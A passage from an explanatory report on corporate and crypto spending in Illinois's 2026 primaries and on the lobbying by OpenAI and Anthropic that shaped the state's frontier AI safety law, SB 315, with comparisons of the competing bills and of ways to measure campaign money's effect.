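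| 12th | Paul Kendrick | $142,000 | $230,000 | – | Won with 47.5% |
| 13th | Adam Braun | $106,000 | $172,000 | $468,000 | Fourth of five, 10.9% |
| 34th | Aja Kearney | $49,000 | – | $291,000 | Lost, 40.9% in the Chicago part |
| 40th | Jaime Andrade | $43,000 | – | $364,000 | Lost, 44.0% |

Kearney and Andrade shared the remaining $159,000 or so of Meta's spending. The ratio of Kendrick's share to Braun's hardly changed from the early count to the later one. If the same was true of Kearney and Andrade, Kearney received about $85,000 and Andrade about $74,000.

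Meta's spending was large for such small elections. About 18,300 people voted in Kendrick's primary, so Meta spent more than $12 per voter to help him. By comparison, Fairshake spent about $8 per voter against Juliana Stratton.

All 39 payments went to one company, Progressive Campaign Solutions LLC. Meta promised to keep its advertising positive, and Miller found that none of the independent committees he tracked had attacked an incumbent by 13 March. But American Future was still sending negative mail about its candidates' opponents in the final week, when legislative campaigns often switch to positive messages.

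### One win and three losses

The seat Kendrick sought was open because Margaret Croke was running for state comptroller. He beat Litcy Ludvic Kurisinkal by almost 24 points, and Karim Lakhani and Mac Lebuhn finished further back. Meta's money may have helped him become better known, but a margin that wide suggests he had other advantages.

Braun did worst, although Meta and American Future spent more on his race than on any of the other three. Demi Palecek won the open 13th District seat with 42.7 percent, followed by James O'Brien with 27.1 percent and Sunjay Kumar with 13.4 percent. The two committees had spent $640,000 on the race by 13 March, or about $220 for each of Braun's 2,915 votes. American Future spent some of its share on attacks against O'Brien, which may have helped Palecek more than Braun.

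The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from Gambling Interests* reported that Palecek's campaign attacked Braun for his support from DraftKings and "MAGA billionaire" Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Stratton was using a similar label against Fairshake. Palecek could link Braun to Zuckerberg because state filings named Meta as the committee's donor before the vote.

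Braun's career also gave her an easier target. He had registered as a lobbyist in January 2025 with a law firm whose clients included DraftKings and other betting companies. Miller describes him as DraftKings' former statehouse lobbyist. A voter who disliked corporate influence could have rejected Braun without thinking about Meta.

In the 34th District, Kearney lost to Cleopatra Cowley, her only opponent, who won 59.1 percent in the Chicago part of the district.

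Andrade's loss was the most surprising, since incumbents usually win legislative primaries. Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, an immigrant rights organizer, beat him by 1,967 votes. Common Ground Collective, a committee led by the Chicago financier Michael Sacks, also supported Andrade. It spent $346,000 on the race and attacked Alvelo-Rivera for missing a couple of elections and for criticizing the Democratic Party. American Future spent $364,000 and Meta spent an estimated $74,000, bringing the three committees' total to more than $780,000. Meta provided only about a tenth of that, so Andrade's defeat is weak evidence about how voters saw Meta.

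### How much outside spending grew

Miller counted $5.5 million in independent expenditures on state races in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 March, compared with a little over $500,000 in the 2024 legislative primaries. He called the new level "without precedent".

The comparison overstates the increase, however, because the 2026 total includes the comptroller's race and there was no statewide race in 2024. Common Ground Collective alone spent $1.35 million supporting Croke for comptroller. That leaves at most $4.15 million for legislative races, about eight times the 2024 figure. The 2024 primaries were also unusually quiet. In 2022, when redistricting had created many open seats, outside groups spent about $2 million on legislative primaries, so spending roughly doubled between 2022 and 2026.

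The type of spender changed as well. The biggest spender in 2022 was INCS Action, a group that supports charter schools and received large contributions from the family that founded Walmart. In 2024, about half of the money came from the Illinois Education Association, a teachers' union that supported Republicans against members of the far-right Freedom Caucus. In 2026, at least three-quarters of the legislative spending came from American Future and Making Our Tomorrow, both funded by companies with specific complaints about taxes and regulation.

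### American Future's seven wins

American Future mainly objected to taxes. Illinois had begun charging 25 cents on every sports bet, and betting fell by 15 percent from a year earlier, according to In These Times' *Betting Against Increased Taxes, DraftKings Is Spending Big on Illinois State Races*. IPM Newsroom reported that the betting companies also wanted to stop municipalities from taxing them. The committee spent more than $2.5 million on ten state legislative races in the Chicago area and won seven.

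That record looks much better than Meta's, but several of the wins were easy:

- Fran Hurley had no opponent on the ballot for her state Senate seat.
- Representatives Kam Buckner and Aaron Ortiz were incumbents who won about 74 and 65 percent in Chicago.
- Senator Emil Jones III was also an incumbent and won 67 percent in the Chicago part of his district. American Future spent more on his race than on any other, $577,000.
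- Senator Sara Feigenholtz had a closer race, winning 55 percent, but the state's Democrats were spending $190,000 to defend her too.
- Shantel Franklin and Saba Haider won contested open seats, in races where American Future spent $308,000 and $252,000.

American Future won only two of the four contested open seats it entered, losing Braun's and Kearney's. Overall, it lost three of its ten races, but it spent $1.12 million on those three, or about 43 percent of its Illinois money. About 59 percent of Meta's money went to losing candidates. The two groups' results are therefore closer when measured by spending than by races, of which Meta won one in four and American Future won seven in ten.

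### Did voters reject Meta?

The two committees entered 11 races between them, and the results divide neatly:

| Committees supporting the candidate | Races | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Meta only | 1 | 1 |
| American Future only | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 0 |

Meta's candidate won the only race in which Meta and American Future did not back the same candidate. In the three races Meta's candidates lost, American Future spent more than three times as much as Meta, so voters saw much more money from betting companies than from Meta. The results don't show whether voters were reacting against corporate money or, if they were, whether they were reacting to Meta or DraftKings.

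The table is weak evidence that support from both industries was especially damaging, since three races are very few and the candidates had other problems. Palecek attacked Braun over both committees, but Braun was also a lobbyist in a crowded primary, and Andrade faced a strong challenger from the left. American Future's other races were easier to win whether or not Meta took part, since they included four incumbents who won comfortably or fairly comfortably and one unopposed candidate.

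Franklin's victory is also evidence against a general revolt over corporate money, which did not disqualify a candidate whom progressives liked for other reasons. She won the nomination for La Shawn Ford's old House seat with American Future's help. *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026), by the progressive group United Working Families, condemned billionaires' spending in the primary and congratulated both Alvelo-Rivera, whom American Future had opposed, and Franklin, whom it had supported.

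### After Illinois

Miller reported that some people saw the primary spending as a test and wondered whether companies like DraftKings and Meta would later attack incumbents. He thought legislators who already "loathe" primary opponents might begin to fear them if a special interest could back one.

The betting companies' spending soon showed that the worry was reasonable. By mid-June, American Future was running ads and sending mail in Maryland that portrayed Frank Conaway Jr., a sitting Democratic delegate, as an ally of President Trump, Baltimore Brew (2026) reported. The Colorado Sun (2026) counted roughly $1.25 million from the committee in that state's Democratic legislative primaries and could not establish exactly why. The money came through Win for America, a national organization that had raised about $48 million from DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics and Bet365, according to Axios'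 *DraftKings, FanDuel, Fanatics, Bet365 fund sports gambling super PAC* (2026). It had spent more than $20 million on primaries in six states by early April. In Alabama, a group funded by FanDuel and DraftKings spent more than $2.2 million against one Republican state senate candidate, Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026) reported. That is nearly as much as American Future spent on all ten of its Illinois races.

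Meta's effort was also national. The company names four political organizations that it uses to support state candidates:

- The American Technology Excellence Project, which Meta launched in September 2025, supports candidates from both parties. Meta said it was investing "tens of millions" of dollars in it. Brian Baker, a Republican operative, runs it with Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm.
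- Forge the Future Project works in Republican races. It received $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million in the first three months of 2026, according to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*.
- Making Our Tomorrow, its Democratic counterpart, received the same $2.75 million and spent about half as much.
- Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California concentrates on that state.

Illinois is the only state with a readily available tally of wins and losses in Meta's races, so its record of one win in four may not be typical of the other groups. By the end of March, Meta's group in Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow, had spent only about a quarter of what it had received, leaving roughly $2 million for later elections.

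## AI companies' lobbying on Illinois AI bills in spring 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival AI bills in the Illinois legislature, but by mid-May both supported SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and hire outside auditors every year. It omits the protection from lawsuits in OpenAI's bill and the child-protection rules in the bill Anthropic preferred.

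### OpenAI's bill, SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444 on 4 February, six weeks before the primary. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) described the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. It dealt with "critical harms", meaning disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. These included attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons made with the help of an AI model.

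A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also meet the publishing conditions by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

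SB 3444 would have changed what victims had to prove. Suppose a company released a model without testing it properly, and someone used it to make a pathogen that killed 200 people. The families could normally sue for negligence, which requires showing that the company had not taken reasonable care. Under the bill, if the company had published its documents, the families would have had to prove that it acted recklessly or meant to cause the deaths.

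The threshold also meant that a company whose model contributed to 99 deaths would face ordinary negligence claims, while one whose model contributed to 100 could qualify for the liability shield.

Law professors criticized the bill in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically doesn't consider a company's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

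OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill's liability shield would have given companies a reason to publish safety documents, but the bill had no other means of enforcement, so a company that published nothing would only have lost the shield. The shield would also have been a generous reward for documents that the major developers were already publishing voluntarily, according to the findings in a competing bill.

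### The bills Anthropic preferred

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in mid-April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". AI Directory's *Anthropic opposes Illinois AI liability bill OpenAI backed*, which summarizes reporting by WIRED, says that Anthropic had lobbied the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, and other lawmakers, and had described its talks with him about changing the bill as "promising".

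Anthropic supported SB 3261, sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, and its House counterpart, HB 4705, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech. Both sponsors are Democrats from Chicago's northern suburbs. The bills, both titled the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered companies that developed the most powerful models and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. They also covered chatbot companies with at least $25 million in revenue and a million monthly users, if minors were likely to use the chatbot.

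The large developers would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing the risk of catastrophic incidents, meaning those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The chatbot companies would have needed a similar plan for risks to children, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Both would have had 15 days to report safety incidents to the attorney general.

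SB 3261's strongest provision barred a large developer from using or releasing a model if doing so "would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk". A company that had published every required document could still break the law by releasing such a model.

SB 3261 would have required a report after a child's injury or death and let the attorney general seek penalties from a company that broke the act's rules. It gave families no new right to sue, though they would have kept any claims they had under existing law. Munis overstated the bill in writing that it would hold developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

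### The April hearings

On 9 and 10 April, a Senate subcommittee held online hearings on nearly 50 bills about AI, privacy, education and data centers. The main industry witness was Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a national technology lobbying group. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would be hard for smaller companies to follow, and that Illinois could become a "compliance outlier" where some companies might stop operating.

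Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supports AI safety legislation, replied that at least seven families had sued AI companies after children who had used chatbots killed themselves. He also said that at least three leading developers had disclosed that their models might meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

SB 3444 would not have blocked lawsuits like those seven, because each concerned far fewer than 100 people. It would have blocked negligence claims over a large biological attack, Wisor's other example. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, told the senators that lawsuits under existing law were not enough for more powerful systems but provided "an essential basis" for other laws. The bill would have removed part of that basis in the cases with the most victims.

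Several lawmakers wanted to make it easier to sue AI companies. Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican, had a bill to hold companies liable for physical or financial harm caused by a chatbot's false or dangerous information. She said that large corporations "shouldn’t be allowed to hide behind a computer algorithm" (Schweikert, *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*). OpenAI was asking the legislature for legal protection when members of both parties were worried that companies already had too much.

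### OpenAI disowns the safe harbor

Senate Democrats announced a package of eight bills on 13 May. Edly-Allen sponsored SB 315, the bill on frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable and costly models. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that the bill came out of closed-door talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital.

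Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the bill that week. James Hartmann, a lobbyist for Anthropic, told the Senate Executive Committee that the company supported it. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said the United States should ultimately have national standards, but that without federal action, state laws like this one were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach".

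OpenAI also disowned the main provision of SB 3444. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Isabel Miller, 2026), a post on the Illinois politics site Capitol Fax. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people had taken as an endorsement.

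That explanation is hard to accept because the safe harbor was the center of the bill. In the text on the Illinois General Assembly site, the publishing requirements are conditions a developer must meet to avoid liability, so anyone who supported the bill as written supported the shield. OpenAI had also told WIRED in April that it backed the bill's approach, and the subcommittee had heard the bill as an OpenAI initiative. Niedermeyer may have described OpenAI's position accurately as of May, but it looks like the company had changed its position.

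OpenAI didn't give up much by changing it. Experts had told Fortune and WIRED that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had called it a contender for the "worst state AI bill of all time". One reader commented on the Capitol Fax post that people often file a bill with the best terms they can imagine so they have something to give away later. That would fit what happened, but no one involved has confirmed it. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, the day after it passed SB 315, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

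### How the bills compare

HB 4705 was the House version of SB 3261, so the two share a column in this table.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 and HB 4705 | SB 315, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or $100 million in computing costs | Developers with $500 million in revenue; chatbot companies with $25 million and a million monthly users | Mainly developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
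| Main duties | None, but publishing safety documents brings protection | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 15 days; don't release unreasonably dangerous models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; file ownership and contact details with the state |
| Outside audits | None in the official summary | Every year, for large developers | Every year, for large developers |
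| Child protection | None | Plans and incident reports for chatbots | None |
| Liability for disasters | Only if the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | Existing law applies | Existing law applies |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation for developers, $50,000 for chatbot companies | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

SB 315 and the Anthropic-backed bills shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

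SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, explicitly rules out a safe harbor. Its duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The act also doesn't create a new right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek its main penalties.

### Whose "red lines"?

The child-protection rules were the most visible provisions dropped in the negotiations. Edly-Allen had sponsored them in SB 3261. She told Capitol News Illinois that she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks, but she did not say who had set the red lines.

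Anthropic was probably not responsible, since it supported the stricter HB 4705. OpenAI or another chatbot company is a natural suspect, but there is no direct evidence against any of them. The rules would have applied to any chatbot company of moderate size, so many firms with no stake in the debate about catastrophic risk had reason to object.

Edly-Allen also had a version ready without those rules. SB 315's title matches that of her earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, although Transformer described SB 315 as first introduced in February as SB 3261. Both SB 315 and SB 3312 direct incident reports to the state's emergency management agency, and SB 3312's summary mentions neither child protection nor audits. SB 315 therefore looks like SB 3312 with the audits from SB 3261 added. If so, the negotiators were choosing between parts of her two proposals, which makes it harder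 to say that a company forced her to give something up.

Some protection for children moved into another bill in the package, Senator Laura Ellman's SB 316. It would require companion-style chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to a machine. It would also bar chatbots aimed at minors from producing sexually explicit material. *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* (Schweikert, 2026) does not mention any duty in SB 316 to publish a child-protection plan or report injuries to the state. Those duties in SB 3261 would have shown the public how companies assessed the danger.

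Fear of the Trump administration doesn't explain the change well. The president had threatened in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but the White House had said it would leave alone laws that protect children. So the child-protection rules were probably the part of SB 3261 least likely to face a federal challenge.

### What else changed

The ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was also dropped, which may matter more than the loss of the child-protection rules. SB 315 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model, and to follow their own frameworks. A developer whose framework allows the release of a dangerous model can release it without breaking the law.

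SB 315 also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 3261 would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. SB 315 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model and nobody had yet been hurt, the company would not have to report the theft to Illinois as a critical safety incident. SB 315 likewise counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, whereas SB 3261 required only that the event show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

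Illinois probably took the narrower wording from other states' laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025.

SB 315 is stricter than SB 3261 in other ways. Developers have three days to report an incident instead of 15, and the maximum penalty triples to $3 million for repeat violations. Even that is at most 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, so bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine.

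The law is weaker than the bill Anthropic first supported, probably in large part because the industry wanted state rules to match. A Capitol News Illinois story, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, reported that lawmakers were seeking a common national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". This helps explain why the bill resembled California's and New York's, but it doesn't show that a company asked lawmakers to remove any particular clause. Cunningham also had his own reason for wanting a common standard, because he thought three large states acting together would have more influence over the industry than Illinois alone.

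### The audits that survived

The annual audit is the one major requirement that goes beyond California's and New York's laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a significant new obligation "with no analog" in either. New York's bill originally required audits too, but lawmakers removed the requirement after industry opposition, according to the Transformer report.

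TechNet objected to outside audits in Illinois as well, Capitol News Illinois reported. It lost, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits, had endorsed the bill. Their support would have made it harder for the trade group to argue that the requirement was unworkable.

Each large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, lists any material deviations, and assesses whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

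These rules on independence and publication are stronger than those in SB 3261, which required only a "reputable" auditor and did not make the company publish the report. But SB 3261 would have let the attorney general inspect the full report on request. SB 315 entitles state officials only to a redacted version, and the developer initially decides what to redact. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can, but officials who doubt the justification may have trouble checking it.

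The audit also checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, but does not certify that its model is safe. An auditor could give a clean report to a developer that followed every step of a poor safety framework. The audit is still useful because a company that promised to test its models and then skipped the tests would have to hide this from an outsider with access to its records.

### The case against differing state rules

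Industry groups in Springfield, like Leading the Future, had a reasonable point about the cost of following many different state laws. Even one state's rules can be hard to follow. Andrew Cunningham of the Illinois Chamber of Commerce gave the example of a law Illinois passed in 2024 against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, which took effect before the state had adopted rules explaining how to comply.

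SB 315 addresses most of that concern. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. It reports that OpenAI calls the approach "reverse federalism", with matching state laws serving as a national standard until Congress passes one. Senator Cunningham estimated that the three states made up about 40 percent of the American AI market. SB 315 also bars Chicago and other local governments from making their own rules for frontier models.

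The audit is an exception to the matching rules, but it adds less complexity than the word "patchwork" suggests because a developer can use one safety framework in all three states and have an auditor check it once. The audit costs money but doesn't require a different model for Illinois. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small companies are largely exempt.

SB 315 also lets developers comply by following federal rules, which both companies say they would prefer. The state can designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that follows it then counts as complying with the Illinois law to that extent. The federal standard must be about as strict as the Illinois law or stricter, and it must include independent audits. Separately, Congress could override the Illinois law.

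### The votes and the start dates

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a predatory lending law. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records four Senate floor amendments, one of which replaced the whole text with the AI bill. Legislators often replace a bill's text this way to move legislation quickly late in a session. The Senate and House then had two weeks to agree.

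The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House, where Didech had become its sponsor, passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Didech's own bill, HB 4705, never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) page shows that the House returned it to the Rules Committee on 27 March, although members continued to discuss it into May.

Pritzker signed SB 315 in Chicago on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Latham & Watkins gives the date as 7 July, but news outlets reported the signing on 6 July. At the ceremony, Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that two of the industry's best-known companies had endorsed the bill.

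Accounts of the start date differ because the law takes effect in two stages. Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* gives 1 January 2028, while the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* gives 1 January 2027. Both dates matter:

- From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a fee toward the cost of running the program. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers have no later date, so they start then too.
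- From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.

Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers had postponed the main duties from 2027. SB 3261 would have started all of its rules on 1 January 2027, so companies got an extra year before the most demanding ones applied. The Daily Herald article gives the threshold for a catastrophe as $1 million in property damage, but the threshold in the law is $1 billion.

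### A federal challenge?

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". He also threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband grants. Senator Cunningham said Illinois would act anyway, and Edly-Allen told the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent."

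In mid-June, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* found no indication that the administration had sued any state over an AI law or withheld money. No lawsuit against the Illinois law or amendment to it has come to light since. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, published a report on 22 October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*, that treats the Illinois law as enacted, alongside California's and New York's.

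The administration may be waiting until the law has more effect, since its main duties don't begin until 2028. The law would also be awkward to attack as hostile to business, given who endorsed it.

### Did the primary money influence lawmakers?

No evidence links the industry's primary spending to any lawmaker's position on these bills. In an April article, Schweikert described both the millions of dollars from AI donors and the debate in Springfield, but did not report that one had affected the other.

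Most of the AI money supported candidates who could not vote on SB 315. Think Big spent its Illinois money on Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, neither of whom was in the state legislature. Meta's committee supported four state House candidates, but only Jaime Andrade was already a member, and any newcomers who won would not take office until January 2027. Robert Peters and La Shawn Ford were still state legislators that spring, but the crypto industry funded the spending against them.

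The votes can't settle the question because every Democrat who voted supported the bill. Nobody in the House opposed it, and the five senators who did were all Republicans. Think Big and Meta's Illinois committee had spent their money in Democratic primaries, so the votes can't show a difference between Democrats who had received help and those who had not.

The spending could more easily have influenced the bill before the votes, while lawmakers and lobbyists were privately negotiating it. A senator who saw the industry spend millions in March might have been more willing to accept its proposed changes in May. No participant has said this happened, and the companies had a simpler source of influence because lawmakers wanted a bill that the largest developers would publicly support.

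## How much difference the money made

Crypto companies, AI investors and Meta put about $17.5 million into the Illinois primaries through their political committees, and roughly 84 percent of it went to campaigns that failed. They did much better by number of campaigns, getting the result they wanted in five of 11. Neither figure measures how many votes the money changed, but in most of these contests it probably changed some votes without changing the winner.

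### Every campaign in one table

The congressional sums come from FEC filings and trackers based on them. Fairshake's total against Stratton includes spending reported up to 31 July. Meta's sums come from state filings, and those for Kearney and Andrade are estimates.

| Group | Contest | Candidate | For or against | Sum | Candidate's result | Result sought? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake and Protect Progress | US Senate | Juliana Stratton | Against | $10,120,052 | Won | No |
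| Protect Progress | US Senate | Robin Kelly | For | $335,917 | Lost | No |
| Protect Progress | US Senate | Raja Krishnamoorthi | For | $30,183 | Lost | No |
| Fairshake | US House, 7th | La Shawn Ford | Against | $2,475,780 | Won | No |
| Fairshake | US House, 2nd | Robert Peters | Against | $817,066 | Lost | Yes |
| Protect Progress | US House, 8th | Melissa Bean | For | About $557,000 | Won | Yes |
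| Protect Progress | US House, 13th | Nikki Budzinski | For | $41,930 | Won | Yes |
| Think Big | US House, 2nd | Jesse Jackson Jr. | For | $1,430,036 | Lost | No |
| Think Big | US House, 8th | Melissa Bean | For | $1,138,421 | Won | Yes |
| Making Our Tomorrow (Meta) | State House, 12th | Paul Kendrick | For | About $230,000 | Won | Yes |
| Making Our Tomorrow (Meta) | State House, 13th | Adam Braun | For | About $172,000 | Lost | No |
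| Making Our Tomorrow (Meta) | State House, 34th | Aja Kearney | For | About $85,000 | Lost | No |
| Making Our Tomorrow (Meta) | State House, 40th | Jaime Andrade | For | About $74,000 | Lost | No |

### Reconciling the totals

The crypto rows add up to $14.38 million, slightly more than the $14.2 million that White counted. Late filings explain most of the gap. On voting day, *Crypto Money Targets Illinois Democratic Primary in Fight To Shape Next Congress* (2026) reported that Fairshake had spent $9.9 million against Stratton and Protect Progress had spent $285,008 supporting Kelly, and both figures rose afterward. White wrote in *Issue 103* of her newsletter that the money went to the Senate race and eight House districts. The Senate race and the four House districts in the table already account for the whole total, so any other districts can have received only a little.

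White's $14.2 million, Think Big's $2.57 million and Meta's $750,000 budget come to $17.5 million. The table gives the same total because its higher crypto figure happens to offset the part of Meta's budget missing from the itemized payments.

The Associated Press report gives a figure of "almost $20 million" for crypto and AI groups and doesn't mention Meta, so the comparable figure from the table is just under $17 million. Two errors could account for nearly all of the difference. Brown included about $1 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had canceled that campaign, and reported "millions more" in support for Kelly and Krishnamoorthi, where the filings show $366,000. If "millions" meant $2 million, the two errors add $2.6 million and bring the total to $19.6 million. This is a guess, because Brown did not publish the calculation behind the headline figure.

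### Three ways to keep score

The simplest method is to count how often each group got the result it wanted. The crypto committees did so in three of the five contests they entered, Think Big in one of two, and Meta in one of four.

Crypto's results look very different when measured in dollars. The money spent against Peters and for Bean and Budzinski was $1.42 million, or 10 percent of the crypto total. White counted the other 90 percent as wasted, adding $10.3 million in the Senate race to $2.5 million against Ford for $12.8 million of the $14.2 million total. Think Big spent $1.14 million for Bean, 44 percent of its total, and Kendrick received about 41 percent of Meta's money.

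The last method counts a race as an upset if the leader in early polls lost. The Senate race was an upset, since Krishnamoorthi led Stratton by 21 points in January, according to Emerson College Polling's *Majority (84%) Undecided in Republican Senate Primary* (2026). So was the 2nd District race, where Jackson led Miller by 15 points in December. Ford and Bean were ahead in early polls and won, and Peters was far behind and lost. The last two columns omit Budzinski's race and Meta's four contests because coverage of them gives no early polls.

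| Group | Campaigns that succeeded | Money behind them | Upsets in its favor | Upsets against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 3 of 5 | $1.42 million of $14.38 million (10%) | 0 | 1 |
| Think Big | 1 of 2 | $1.14 million of $2.57 million (44%) | 0 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 of 4 | $0.23 million of $0.56 million (41%) | – | – |
| All | 5 of 11 (45%) | $2.78 million of $17.51 million (16%) | 0 | 2 |

Judged by early polls, no group turned a likely defeat into a victory, and both upsets went against the group that had spent money. This doesn't show that the money did harm, because early polls are a poor baseline. In those for the Senate race and the 2nd and 8th Districts, close to half of voters, or more, were undecided. Krishnamoorthi and Jackson were also much better known than their opponents at the time, and a lead that comes from name recognition often shrinks once other candidates start to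 advertise.

### How Fairshake could claim success

On election night, Fairshake's spokesman Geoff Vetter congratulated "pro-crypto leaders like Donna Miller, Melissa Bean, and Rep. Nikki Budzinski", according to a CoinDesk story reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC (2026). All three had won, but Fairshake had spent nothing to support Miller. It had instead attacked Peters, who finished 28 points behind her. Vetter did not immediately answer CoinDesk's questions about Stratton's and Ford's victories.

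Other tallies from that week differ just as much. CoinDesk's next story, also on MEXC, said the industry had supported three winners and one loser. The Washington Examiner's *AIPAC and crypto money falls short in Illinois primary races* reported that only one of Fairshake's four preferred candidates had won. The article also attributed more than $1 million in support for Jackson to crypto, but that money came from Think Big, so its count may include a candidate Fairshake never backed.

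White's 90 percent figure reflects Fairshake's aims better than a count of wins, which gives Budzinski's race as much weight as Stratton's. But her calculation only shows where the money went and who won. Calling the money "wasted" implies that the ads had no useful effect, which a lost race doesn't establish.

### Why winning and losing don't measure an effect

Fairshake's support for Budzinski, who won by 52 points, was much like spending against candidates who had little chance of winning. If it had spent $5,000 against each of the seven minor candidates in the Senate primary, none of whom got more than 5 percent of the vote, it could have reported seven more victories for $35,000 without changing anything.

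The opposite problem arises when a group attacks a candidate because she might win. Fairshake had no reason to spend $10 million against someone who was going to lose anyway. A group that spends only against strong candidates will often lose, even if its ads work.

Spending by other groups also makes the effect hard to see. Illinois Future PAC spent about $12 million for Stratton, and IPM Newsroom reported that the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association spent about $250,000 more on mail to over 80,000 households. If Fairshake's ads cost her votes and her allies' ads won back a similar number, the result would look as if neither side's ads had worked.

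Candidates with more money often win, but donors also prefer candidates who are likely to win. The election results alone therefore don't support The American Prospect's conclusion that money "did dictate the outcome in a majority of the contested races". Measuring the effect of the spending requires comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who didn't.

### What experiments show about persuasion

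*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments. In a typical one, a campaign contacts randomly selected voters, and researchers compare their votes with those of voters who weren't contacted. The paper's best estimate was that contact in the last two months of a general election persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman think this is because most voters follow their party by then.

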